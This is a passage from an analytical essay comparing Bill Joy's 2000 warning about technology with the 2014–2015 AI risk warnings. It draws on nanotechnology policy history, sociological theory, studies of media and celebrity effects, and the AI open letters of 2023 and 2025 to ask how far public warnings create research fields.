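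John Seely Brown, director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, raised a different objection in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision because he described technology advancing rapidly and left out the people who might slow it down. Futurists in the 1950s, they noted, had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers boycotted them.

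Brown and Duguid (2001) pointed out in *Don't Count Society Out* that as late as 1974, experts had predicted about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, when there were in fact about 100. They thought that forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as though the first step made the rest easy. They also reported that experts at a 2000 conference at MIT, asked to rate the possibility of robots eventually displacing people on a scale from zero to five, had collectively answered zero.

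Brown and Duguid's history is good, but it supports Joy more than they intended. Consumers boycotted modified crops because activists had alarmed them, so social restraints on technology depend on somebody giving a warning. Brown and Duguid partly conceded this in their first reply. They wrote that Thomas Malthus, who had predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells had helped prevent the disasters they foresaw by warning of them. They saw Joy in a similar role, but complained that all three had "thought little about how to respond to that alarm".

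That criticism is fair. Joy closed his essay by hoping for a much larger discussion. He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up through its work with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. He offered no grants and named no problem that a young researcher could start on.

### What existed in AI by 2005

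The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, opened a few months after Joy's essay. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of superintelligent AI, which is close to the opposite of the relinquishment Joy called for. Its founder, Yudkowsky, had been writing about such machines since the 1990s, and he came to see the danger as the main problem while working on how to make one friendly. Joy's essay may have encouraged him or his early donors, but the institute's first plans did not depend on it.

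By the end of 2005 the only other important organisation working on the subject was Bostrom's new institute at Oxford, staffed mostly by philosophers. A computer scientist who had read Joy in 2000 and wanted to make AI safer had almost nowhere to apply for a job or a grant. The claim that the essay launched no lasting field is therefore correct for AI.

Joy's essay may still have had a delayed effect. Hawking told *Focus* about his fear of intelligent computers in 2001, 17 months after the essay appeared, and he could have read or heard about it. If it influenced him, Joy would deserve some credit for the warnings of 2014. But Hawking's comparison of fast computers with slow human evolution was an obvious one for a physicist to make, and he could have thought of it without Joy.

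The American government did respond on a large scale to the threat of engineered disease that Joy feared, though probably not because of him. Spending on defence against biological attack rose steeply after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001. The attacks killed five people and frightened Congress, which explains the increase much better than Joy's magazine essay does.

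### A workshop, a law and two research centres

The best evidence that Joy's essay had some effect comes from nanotechnology. Ball recalls in *Techno-pipe dreams* that nanotechnology, not AI, seemed likely at the time to bring about utopia or disaster. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and its annual budget grew from an initial $270 million to $961 million in 2004. If Joy aimed to stop this research, he failed completely.

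Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy at Arizona State University, nevertheless give Joy substantial credit for the attention paid to nanotechnology's risks. In *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005), they counted 183 mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They considered Joy's essay perhaps as important a stimulus as the new initiative. Both date from early 2000, so yearly counts can't separate their effects. The 2003 count also follows the 2002 publication of Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a bestselling novel about a swarm of murderous nanomachines.

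In September 2000 the NSF held a two-day workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Some participants were clearly responding to Joy. Tenner (2001), in *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, named him and Drexler as examples of new alarm among technology's own leaders, and another contributor subtitled a paper "Why the Future Needs Us".

But officials had other reasons for holding it. According to Physics Today's *the larger world of nano*, they had planned research on ethical, legal and social questions before the initiative began, partly because a similar programme seemed to have calmed public fears about the Human Genome Project. Bennett and Sarewitz point to another precedent. In 1999 the president's committee on information technology, which Joy co-chaired, had recommended research on the social and economic effects of computing. Joy's committee work may have done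 as much for this kind of research as his *Wired* essay did.

Over the next four years the NSF spent about $10 million on the social implications of nanotechnology, the same amount Musk later gave for AI safety. That was less than 0.4 per cent of the $2.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology. The law had required the Human Genome Project to spend 5 per cent on such questions.

The initiative's leaders also worked to discredit Joy's scenario. Its director, Mihail Roco, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley were hostile to Drexler's ideas. After the first burst of publicity, self-replicating machines largely disappeared from mainstream accounts of nanotechnology's social effects. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect, though they admit this is speculation, that the scientists protested so much because Joy's logic was hard to refute. If such machines were possible, giving up the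 research that led to them might be sensible. Smalley also had chemical reasons for thinking that assemblers could not work.

In April 2003, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on nanotechnology's societal implications. The witnesses included Kurzweil, Langdon Winner and the president of Drexler's institute. Winner, a political theorist who wanted ordinary citizens to have more say over technology, proposed citizens' panels. In May he told the newsletter NetFuture that, "much to everybody's surprise", the House had included them in its bill.

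The bill became the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It mainly aimed to advance the technology, but also required research centres to study societal, ethical and environmental concerns alongside their scientific work. Fisher and Mahajan thought this could mark a radical shift in science policy, because those concerns might influence what scientists did in the laboratory. One clause mentioned using nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

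Bennett and Sarewitz see these provisions as a response to the debate that began around the time of Joy's essay. Yet when they asked the congressional staff who had drafted the bill, they heard about more immediate causes:

| Provision | Immediate cause, according to Bennett and Sarewitz |
|---|---|
| Combining social and scientific research | Staff thought it common sense, and knew that the Human Genome Project had kept the two apart |
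| A national centre for social research | Senate staff wanted to help the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat |
| Citizens' panels and similar events | One Democratic representative wanted them in exchange for her support |
| Study of AI beyond human capacity | One representative was worried about it |

Joy does not appear in any of these explanations. He could still have mattered earlier, since a committee is more likely to hold a hearing on a subject people are already arguing about. But the details of the law came from local politics, bargaining and individual interests, not from his demand for relinquishment.

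In August 2004 the NSF invited universities to compete for the centre, offering about $2.6 million a year for five years. The planned total of about $13 million was more than Musk gave to FLI. In 2005 the NSF chose Arizona State and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and supported their centres for about ten years. Bennett and Sarewitz wrote their paper while the competition was open, so they had an interest in presenting the subject as important and neglected.

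A research community did form after Joy's essay and lasted for at least a decade, but the timing fits poorly with the idea that he inspired it. Bennett and Sarewitz found that scholars of science and society had ignored nanotechnology throughout the 1990s and took it up only when federal grants appeared, around 2001.

They also barely addressed the danger Joy feared. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* pointed out that the government had spent nothing on the advanced molecular machines Drexler had described, while ordinary nanotechnology flourished. Ethicists could therefore study either real materials with familiar risks or alarming machines that nobody knew how to build. Much of the new research was about public attitudes and participation, which was useful but did not address how to stop a self-replicating machine.

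### Why 2014–2015 was different

The two episodes differ in at least seven ways.

| | Joy, 2000 | The 2014–2015 warnings and their surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | A leading computer engineer, well known in his industry | A physicist and two businessmen, famous worldwide |
| Request | Stop some research | Hawking's article asked for more research; Musk favoured some regulation; Gates asked for nothing specific |
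| Money | None with the essay; federal money for social research later | Musk's gift, then Open Philanthropy's grants |
| Institutions ready to respond | The Foresight Institute for nanotechnology; almost nothing for AI | MIRI, CSER, FLI and Bostrom's institute |
| Technical research agenda | None in the essay; a few proposals for safer replicators | A long list of research priorities in January 2015, and *Concrete Problems* in 2016 |
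| Expert allies | Kurzweil on the danger but not the remedy; leading chemists hostile | Russell, DeepMind's founders and many signatories of the open letter |
| Visible state of AI | Good at chess, poor at language and learning | Rapid progress in image recognition and speech |

Only the messenger and the request are features of the warnings themselves. The other five, Musk's money included, describe the world around them.

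Brooks and others complained that Hawking and Musk knew too little about AI. Joy had spent 25 years building computers, but his expertise apparently didn't help him much, and his colleagues still rejected his remedy. His essay did attract attention, which Kurzweil attributed to his standing as a leading technologist. Kurzweil compared it with the attention George Soros got for mildly criticising capitalism despite being a financier.

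The difference in what Joy and FLI asked for probably mattered more. Joy asked scientists to abandon work their careers depended on, just as the government was offering them hundreds of millions of dollars to continue it. In 2015 FLI asked AI researchers to do additional work and offered to pay them. A researcher could accept that offer without admitting that anything was wrong with the rest of the field. Asking for research also creates jobs for the people who agree, whereas scientists who give up nanotechnology have no particular reason to form a community with others who have left.

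By 2014 it was also harder to dismiss the danger as a problem for another century. *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil, 2001) reports that Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, answered Joy in 2000 by arguing that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. Brown and Duguid thought that computers' inability to learn would hold them back for a long time. By 2014 computers had suddenly become better at learning, so that objection was no longer convincing, although many experts still thought that human-level AI was far away.

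Open Philanthropy wanted lessons for its own work on AI risk, so Luke Muehlhauser compared several attempts to start new fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) lists molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's version of nanotechnology, among the failures. The simplest explanation is that assemblers may be impossible, but Muehlhauser suggests that the field's advocates also made two mistakes. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemists, the scientists they most needed to recruit. The chemists resented the publicity and kept the advocates out.

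Muehlhauser stresses that he is very uncertain whether these mistakes made much difference. If they did, the 2014–2015 warnings could have done similar harm, because they too brought a small field wide publicity before it had much technical work to show. In AI, however, FLI was already trying to win over scientists in neighbouring fields, which nobody did for Drexler with the chemists in 2000. FLI held its Puerto Rico conference within weeks of Hawking's BBC interview.

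### A theory of intellectual movements

A theory from the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross accounts for much of this difference. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), they argue that new fields and schools of thought grow much as political movements do. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Such a movement needs organisation because it competes for jobs, money and attention that other people already have.

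In a 2014 interview, Frickel rejected the common belief that the best new ideas drive science. He thought ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances. The interviewer was Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, one of the field's few institutes. MIRI published the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), on 28 July, less than a week before Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser was therefore already studying how small fields grow before Musk brought publicity to the field.

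Frickel and Gross make four general claims. A movement is more likely to appear when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with the main trends in their field. It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as research money, jobs and prestige. It also benefits from places where its members can meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments. Finally, its members have to present their ideas to fit the concerns of the people they want to persuade.

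Joy only partly met the first condition. He had high status in the computer industry, but he was complaining about genetics and nanotechnology as well as his own profession, and he had no standing among chemists or biologists. Russell is the best example of a discontented insider in AI. Hawking and Musk were outside the field, so under the theory their complaints carry less weight than Russell's.

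Nanotechnology had plentiful resources, but scholars who studied its social effects received only a small share of the money from an initiative meant to promote the technology. In AI safety, Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the movement's own aims, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon offered jobs.

Joy also had few places to recruit. The Aspen Institute brings together prominent people with established careers, and few of them were likely to switch to working on the safety of molecular machines. By 2016, AI safety researchers had workshops at NIPS and ICML, where graduate students could meet them, hear about an unsolved problem and start working on it.

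The two groups differed most in how they presented their ideas. In calling for "relinquishment", Joy told scientists that their curiosity was dangerous. The open letter and *Concrete Problems* presented safety as something that almost any engineer would want. Frickel and Gross's theory would therefore give most of the credit for AI safety's acceptance to Russell, FLI and the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems*. Famous outsiders would get less credit, for resources they could bring, such as prestige or a donor.

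The theory fits this comparison, but perhaps too easily, because Frickel and Gross derived it from case studies and almost any successful field will turn out to have had money, meetings and respected supporters. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on a philosophy of social science blog, similarly objects that the theory lists conditions that help a movement but gives few details of how they produced a particular result. The theory also doesn't specify how much each condition matters, so if all four were worse in 2000 than in 2015, we can use it to predict which movement would do better but not to identify which condition made the difference.

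### What one failed case can prove

Frickel and Gross examined movements that failed because studying only successes can't show which conditions were missing elsewhere. Joy's essay is valuable for the same reason. His warning was famous but didn't create a research field in AI, so a famous warning isn't always enough to create one.

Few people would defend a claim as strong as "always". A more reasonable one is that a famous warning usually creates a field. Let s be the chance that it does so without other help, and compare someone who thinks s is 0.8 with someone who thinks it is 0.1. They expected Joy to fail with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. His failure therefore favours the second view by a factor of

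(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.8) = 4.5.

Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 18 per cent. One case can't settle the matter, but this one counts against the simplest account of Hawking, Musk and Gates, that their warnings were enough to create a field.

It is much less informative about whether their warnings helped. Write G(w, c) for the growth of AI safety research, where w is 1 if famous people give a warning and 0 if they don't, and c is 1 if the other conditions are favourable and 0 if they aren't. The comparison between Joy's time and 2014–2015 gives

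G(1, 1) − G(1, 0),

which is the effect of better conditions when there is a warning. The effect of the 2014–2015 warnings is

G(1, 1) − G(0, 1).

Joy's essay in 2000 and the statements by Hawking, Musk and Gates in 2014–2015 were all famous warnings, so comparing the two periods can't show what happens without one. If the field responded differently the second time, that shows conditions in the field mattered, but the later response still might not have happened without the warnings.

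| | Poor conditions | Good conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Famous warning | Joy, 2000: no AI safety field | 2014–2015: the field grew |
| No famous warning | AI in the 1990s: no field | Never observed |

To measure the effect of the 2014–2015 warnings, we would need to know how much AI safety work would have grown without them. We can't infer this from the failure of Joy's essay, which is consistent with either fast growth or very little.

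Grouping the other conditions under one letter also hides how many there are. If each of the seven differences in the earlier comparison could be either favourable or unfavourable, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and only two have occurred. We can't tell from Joy's case alone whether a donor would have been enough for him to succeed, or whether he would have failed anyway because AI was so weak in 2000.

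Other fields offer a partial comparison. In Muehlhauser's account, the economic analysis of law became part of mainstream American legal scholarship by the 1980s without a celebrity's warning. He attributes much of its early success to one organiser, Henry Manne, who ran economics courses for law professors and judges and raised the money for them. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. Conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject from 1985 to 1989, and elite universities copied one another in opening centres.

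Bioethics is a closer match because it began as a response to danger. In the 1960s and 1970s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, raised questions that doctors were reluctant to answer. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other early funders helped theologians and philosophers take over much of medical ethics. There were plenty of alarming events, but the field did not depend on a famous outsider to announce them.

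These examples make it more plausible that AI safety could have grown in 2015 without Hawking, Musk or Gates, but they don't show that it would have grown as fast. Wealthy donors had their own reasons to like the economic analysis of law, and bioethicists could point to patients who had already suffered, while AI safety researchers were asking for money to prevent a disaster that many of their colleagues did not expect.

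## Tests from controlled studies and later open letters

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Hawking, Musk and Gates had said nothing, but researchers have used comparison groups to study similar kinds of publicity. They found that newspaper coverage can change which papers scientists cite, and that a film star can prompt women to get a medical test. Citing a paper or getting a test is a much smaller step than moving into a new field. Since 2023, campaigners have also published three open letters about AI, which thousands of people signed. Some money for safety research followed, but work on more powerful systems did not pause.

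### A strike at the New York Times

Scientists cite papers more often when newspapers have covered them. The coverage may bring those papers to scientists' attention, or journalists may just be good at picking important research. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues used a newspaper strike to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers began with articles published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1979. They compared those that the New York Times had covered with articles of the same kind, from the same issues, that it had not. UCSD (1991) announced that the covered articles had received 73 per cent more citations in the first year after publication, and significantly more in each of the first ten years.

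Phillips then looked at a strike that stopped the Times from selling copies for three months in 1978. Its journalists still produced a reduced edition for the record, including reports on medical articles, but the public couldn't read it. If the Times had only been choosing articles that scientists would have cited heavily anyway, scientists should also have cited the articles it chose during the strike unusually often. They didn't, so Phillips concluded that the coverage itself had raised citations.

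Let q be the citation advantage that an article has because it is important, and p the advantage it gets from publicity, both on a logarithmic scale. The 1979 comparison gives

q + p = ln 1.73 ≈ 0.55.

The strike comparison measures the effect of an article's importance alone, and removing that from the total leaves the effect of publicity. Phillips found no sign that importance alone raised citations, but one journal publishes few newsworthy articles in three months, so he could have missed a moderate effect. If importance alone raised citations by 20 per cent, publicity would have raised them by a further 44 per cent (1.73 / 1.20 = 1.44).

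The Phillips study is the closest controlled evidence on researchers' conduct, because citing is part of their work. The nearest parallel in AI is Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence*, which probably led some researchers to read and cite a scholarly book they would otherwise have missed. But a citation takes only one line, and most of the people citing the articles in the Phillips study already worked in medicine. The study also measured which papers got attention, not how much research people did, so newspaper coverage could raise a paper's citations by 73 per cent without bringing any new researchers into the field.

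A later comparison of British and Italian newspapers also suggests that publicity increases citations. Both countries' newspapers used similar criteria to choose papers from the American journal PNAS, but British coverage had about four times as large an effect on citations. That makes sense if scientists everywhere read English. Papers covered in the Italian press got a larger share of their citations from Italy, but Italian newspapers also favoured Italian authors, whom other Italians may cite more anyway.

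Randomised trials on Twitter have found weaker effects. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by 11 scientists with an average of about 15,000 followers each. They took 110 sets of five papers, each set from the same journal and month, tweeted about one randomly chosen paper per set, and left the other four as controls. In the five journals with download figures, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day, but the difference then became erratic. Three years later the tweeted papers had 7 or 12 per cent more citations, depending on the database, but either difference could be due to chance.

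*A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports a similar result for 177 articles. After two years, the articles the journal had tweeted about averaged 5.35 citations and the others averaged 7.09, a difference that could again be due to chance.

These trials don't contradict Phillips's study. The average tweet in Branch and colleagues' experiment brought a paper only 18 clicks, whereas the Times had one of the largest circulations in America and other media often followed its choice of stories. In 2014, Musk's audience was much closer in size to the newspaper's than to a biologist's.

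### What celebrities can get people to do

On 14 May 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times that she had had both breasts removed after learning that she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, which greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Desai and Jena (2016) examined the insurance claims of 9.5 million American women. In the 15 working days before the article, 0.71 women in every 100,000 took a BRCA test each day, and in the 15 days after it 1.13 did. In the same weeks of 2012 the rate had gone from 0.58 to 0.55. The estimated effect is therefore

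(1.13 − 0.71) − (0.55 − 0.58) = 0.45

extra tests a day per 100,000 women, a rise of 64 per cent. This large percentage represents few people. Over 15 days it comes to about seven extra tests per 100,000 women, or one woman in 15,000.

In *The Angelina Jolie effect*, Evans, Barwell and colleagues (2014) note that news stories often increase demand for a health service, but rarely for long. They considered Jolie's story an exception, partly because the media kept returning to it. In *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*, Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018) followed American insurance data until September 2016 and also called the effect long-lasting.

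Their figures leave room for doubt. The monthly rate jumped from 16.0 to 20.7 tests per 100,000 women between May and June 2013, but its growth slowed from 2 per cent a month before the article to 0.5 per cent a month afterwards. If the earlier growth had continued without Jolie, the rate would have caught up after n months, where

16.0 × 1.02ⁿ = 20.7 × 1.005ⁿ,

which gives n ≈ 17. On that assumption, her article raised testing for about a year and a half. Growth might have slowed anyway, in which case the effect lasted longer. The US Supreme Court also struck down key patents on the BRCA genes in June 2013, which allowed other companies to sell tests, so not every later change was due to Jolie.

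The extra tests did not clearly lead to extra operations. According to medwireNews (2016), Desai and Jena found that the share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10 to 7 per cent, and suggested that the publicity had not reached the women who most needed the test. Liede and colleagues followed women for longer and excluded those who already had cancer. They found that preventive mastectomies increased faster after the article, but this acceleration was no longer statistically significant once they also excluded women with very early tumours. The 2014–2015 warnings may have had a similar problem, because very few of the millions of people they reached could do AI safety research.

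*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) is the best source for a randomised test of celebrity itself. The researchers recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities and 9 organisations, with more than 11 million Twitter followers in total, and posted messages promoting vaccination from their accounts in 2015 and 2016. The celebrities appeared as the authors of some messages and retweeted others from ordinary users, usually students. When a follower retweeted a message, Twitter showed the next reader only its author and the last person to share it, so readers two steps away knew that a celebrity was involved only if the celebrity was the author.

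Those readers liked or shared messages 72 per cent more when they could see a celebrity's name. The celebrities' direct followers responded three times as often to messages in the celebrity's own name as to messages the celebrity had passed on. Citing a medical source reduced sharing by 27 per cent. If people behaved similarly in 2014, Hawking's brief remark to the BBC would have spread further than a careful argument with references, but it would have given computer scientists less reason to take it seriously.

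The effects outside Twitter were small. Alatas and her colleagues telephoned some of the followers between two rounds of messages. Seeing about 15 more messages raised the share who knew the campaign's slogan from about 7.8 to 9.4 per cent, a relative increase of 21 per cent. It also slightly improved answers to one of four factual questions, and people reported more vaccinations among their friends and neighbours. Several of these results had borderline statistical significance. They found no effect on respondents' own vaccination decisions, though they could not rule out a substantial one. The calls ended about eleven weeks after the first round of messages, so it is unknown whether any of these effects lasted.

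Jolie and the Indonesian celebrities gave people something easy to do. Sharing a message took a click, government clinics in Indonesia vaccinated people for free, and an American woman could ask her doctor for an existing test. A computer scientist whom Musk persuaded in 2014 would have had to learn a subject with hardly any textbooks and compete for a handful of jobs. The 64 per cent rise in testing therefore can't be used to estimate how many people changed careers. It is a better guide to easy actions, such as buying *Superintelligence* or applying for a grant that FLI was already offering.

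### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A writer in *Undark* suggested that people who build AI point to a hypothetical threat because doing so is much easier than dealing with AI's present harms. This motive might apply to Musk, whose company Tesla announced its Autopilot driving software in October 2014, the month he spoke at MIT, but it can't apply to Hawking, who had no AI product.

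Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that such narratives draw attention away from those harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

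All participants then rated various outcomes of AI. The table gives the average difference between people who had read about existential risk and the control group.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
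| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(† Statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.)

The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential risk, and on most measures did not reduce their worry about immediate harm. One measure of that worry fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, but the fall narrowly missed significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people, they found no such fall. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

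These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or job losses. But participants gave their ratings just after reading, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. Participants had also seen more than a year of news about ChatGPT, and even the control group had probably come across both kinds of warning. In early 2015, when many Americans had heard nothing about AI's recent progress, a warning from Hawking or Musk might have had more influence.

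The stronger version of the charge is that warnings about extinction take money and officials' time away from present harms such as biased software. Readers can worry about both, but money a foundation spends on one isn't available for the other. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

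There is little sign that the warnings drew money away from work on AI's present problems in 2014 and 2015. If Musk had not feared advanced AI, he probably would not have given his $10 million to research on bias instead, and some of it did pay for work on present problems, such as making AI systems explain their decisions. The charge of distraction is more plausible for 2023, when ministers were choosing which dangers to discuss at summits and which to leave for later.

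### Three later letters

The 2023 and 2025 letters are like repeated trials of public warnings, but without a control group. Their organisers published them when people were already alarmed about AI, so progress in AI is a confounder here too.

The Future of Life Institute published the first of these later letters in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not quickly agree, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The pause would not halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder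 Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Bengio and Russell also signed, and the number of signatories eventually passed 30,000.

No leading laboratory agreed to pause. In April OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. A year after the letter, FLI observed that companies had made vast investments in training larger systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

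No government imposed a moratorium either. On the day the letter made headlines, Britain published a plan to "avoid heavy-handed legislation". The government had announced its taskforce on foundation models in mid-March, before the letter came out, so the £100 million it gave the taskforce less than a month after publishing the plan may not have been a response to the letter. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter, became the taskforce's chair in June, so at least one signatory gained influence over public money.

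On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, who had become alarmed by new language models that year. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Gates and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

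Like Hawking's remark to the BBC, the statement named a danger and proposed no remedy, but this time specialists were giving the warning. The organisers hoped to make it easier for other experts to speak up. Politicians responded within days, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". But he had already discussed existential threats with the heads of the three laboratories on 24 May, so the statement did not introduce him to the subject.

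Much more happened in the months after the 2023 open letters than after the warnings of 2014. In July seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their systems before release. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control superintelligence. In December it offered $10 million in research grants, the same sum as Musk's gift to FLI. Governments also acted. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November Britain held an international summit and opened its AI Safety Institute.

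Some of this did not last. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. It is also hard to say how much of it was due to the statement, because ChatGPT had given companies and governments the same reasons to act. In YouGov's polls, Americans were no more concerned about extinction in November 2023 than they had been in April, before the statement.

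In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a more demanding text, whose signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, Duchess of Sussex, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and considered them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In a comment printed by The Daily Beast, Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

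By December 2026 no country had adopted the prohibition, and the leading laboratories had kept releasing more capable models. Within weeks of the statement, one group of researchers published a design for an international agreement to carry out such a prohibition, though they had probably started work earlier. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligence. It had not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Sanders and Casar could have had their own reasons for wanting a ban, so we would need evidence that the bill's drafters drew on the statement before crediting the statement with the bill.

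### Asking for research and asking for restraint

The signatories of the March 2023 and October 2025 open letters asked laboratories to hold back and, like Joy, did not get what they wanted. This fits the contrast between Joy's essay and the 2015 open letter, in which the kind of request seemed to matter more than the fame of the people making it.

The two letters of 2023 can be compared more closely because they came out only ten weeks apart. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement that extinction was a serious risk, but not the call for a pause. Gates didn't sign the call either, saying he didn't think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. These men were evidently willing to warn about AI in public as long as the warning didn't commit anyone to stop developing it.

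The pause letter also called for independent audits and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". It was followed by some of the funding but no pause, although the same people had asked for both, with the same publicity. This doesn't prove that the letter produced the money, because Britain's taskforce and the NSF's safety programme were already under way.

Restraint is also harder to achieve because nearly everyone has to agree to it, whereas a single donor can start a research programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a letter persuades each of five laboratories to pause with probability 0.8, and each of 20 funders to pay for research with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that all five laboratories pause is

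0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

while the chance that at least one funder pays is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The letter is much more persuasive to the laboratories, yet it is more likely to produce research than a pause. Each laboratory has less reason to pause if it expects a rival to continue, but a joint promise to stop might persuade all of them at once.

The failure to win a pause is therefore weak evidence about the 2014–2015 warnings, in which nobody asked laboratories to stop.
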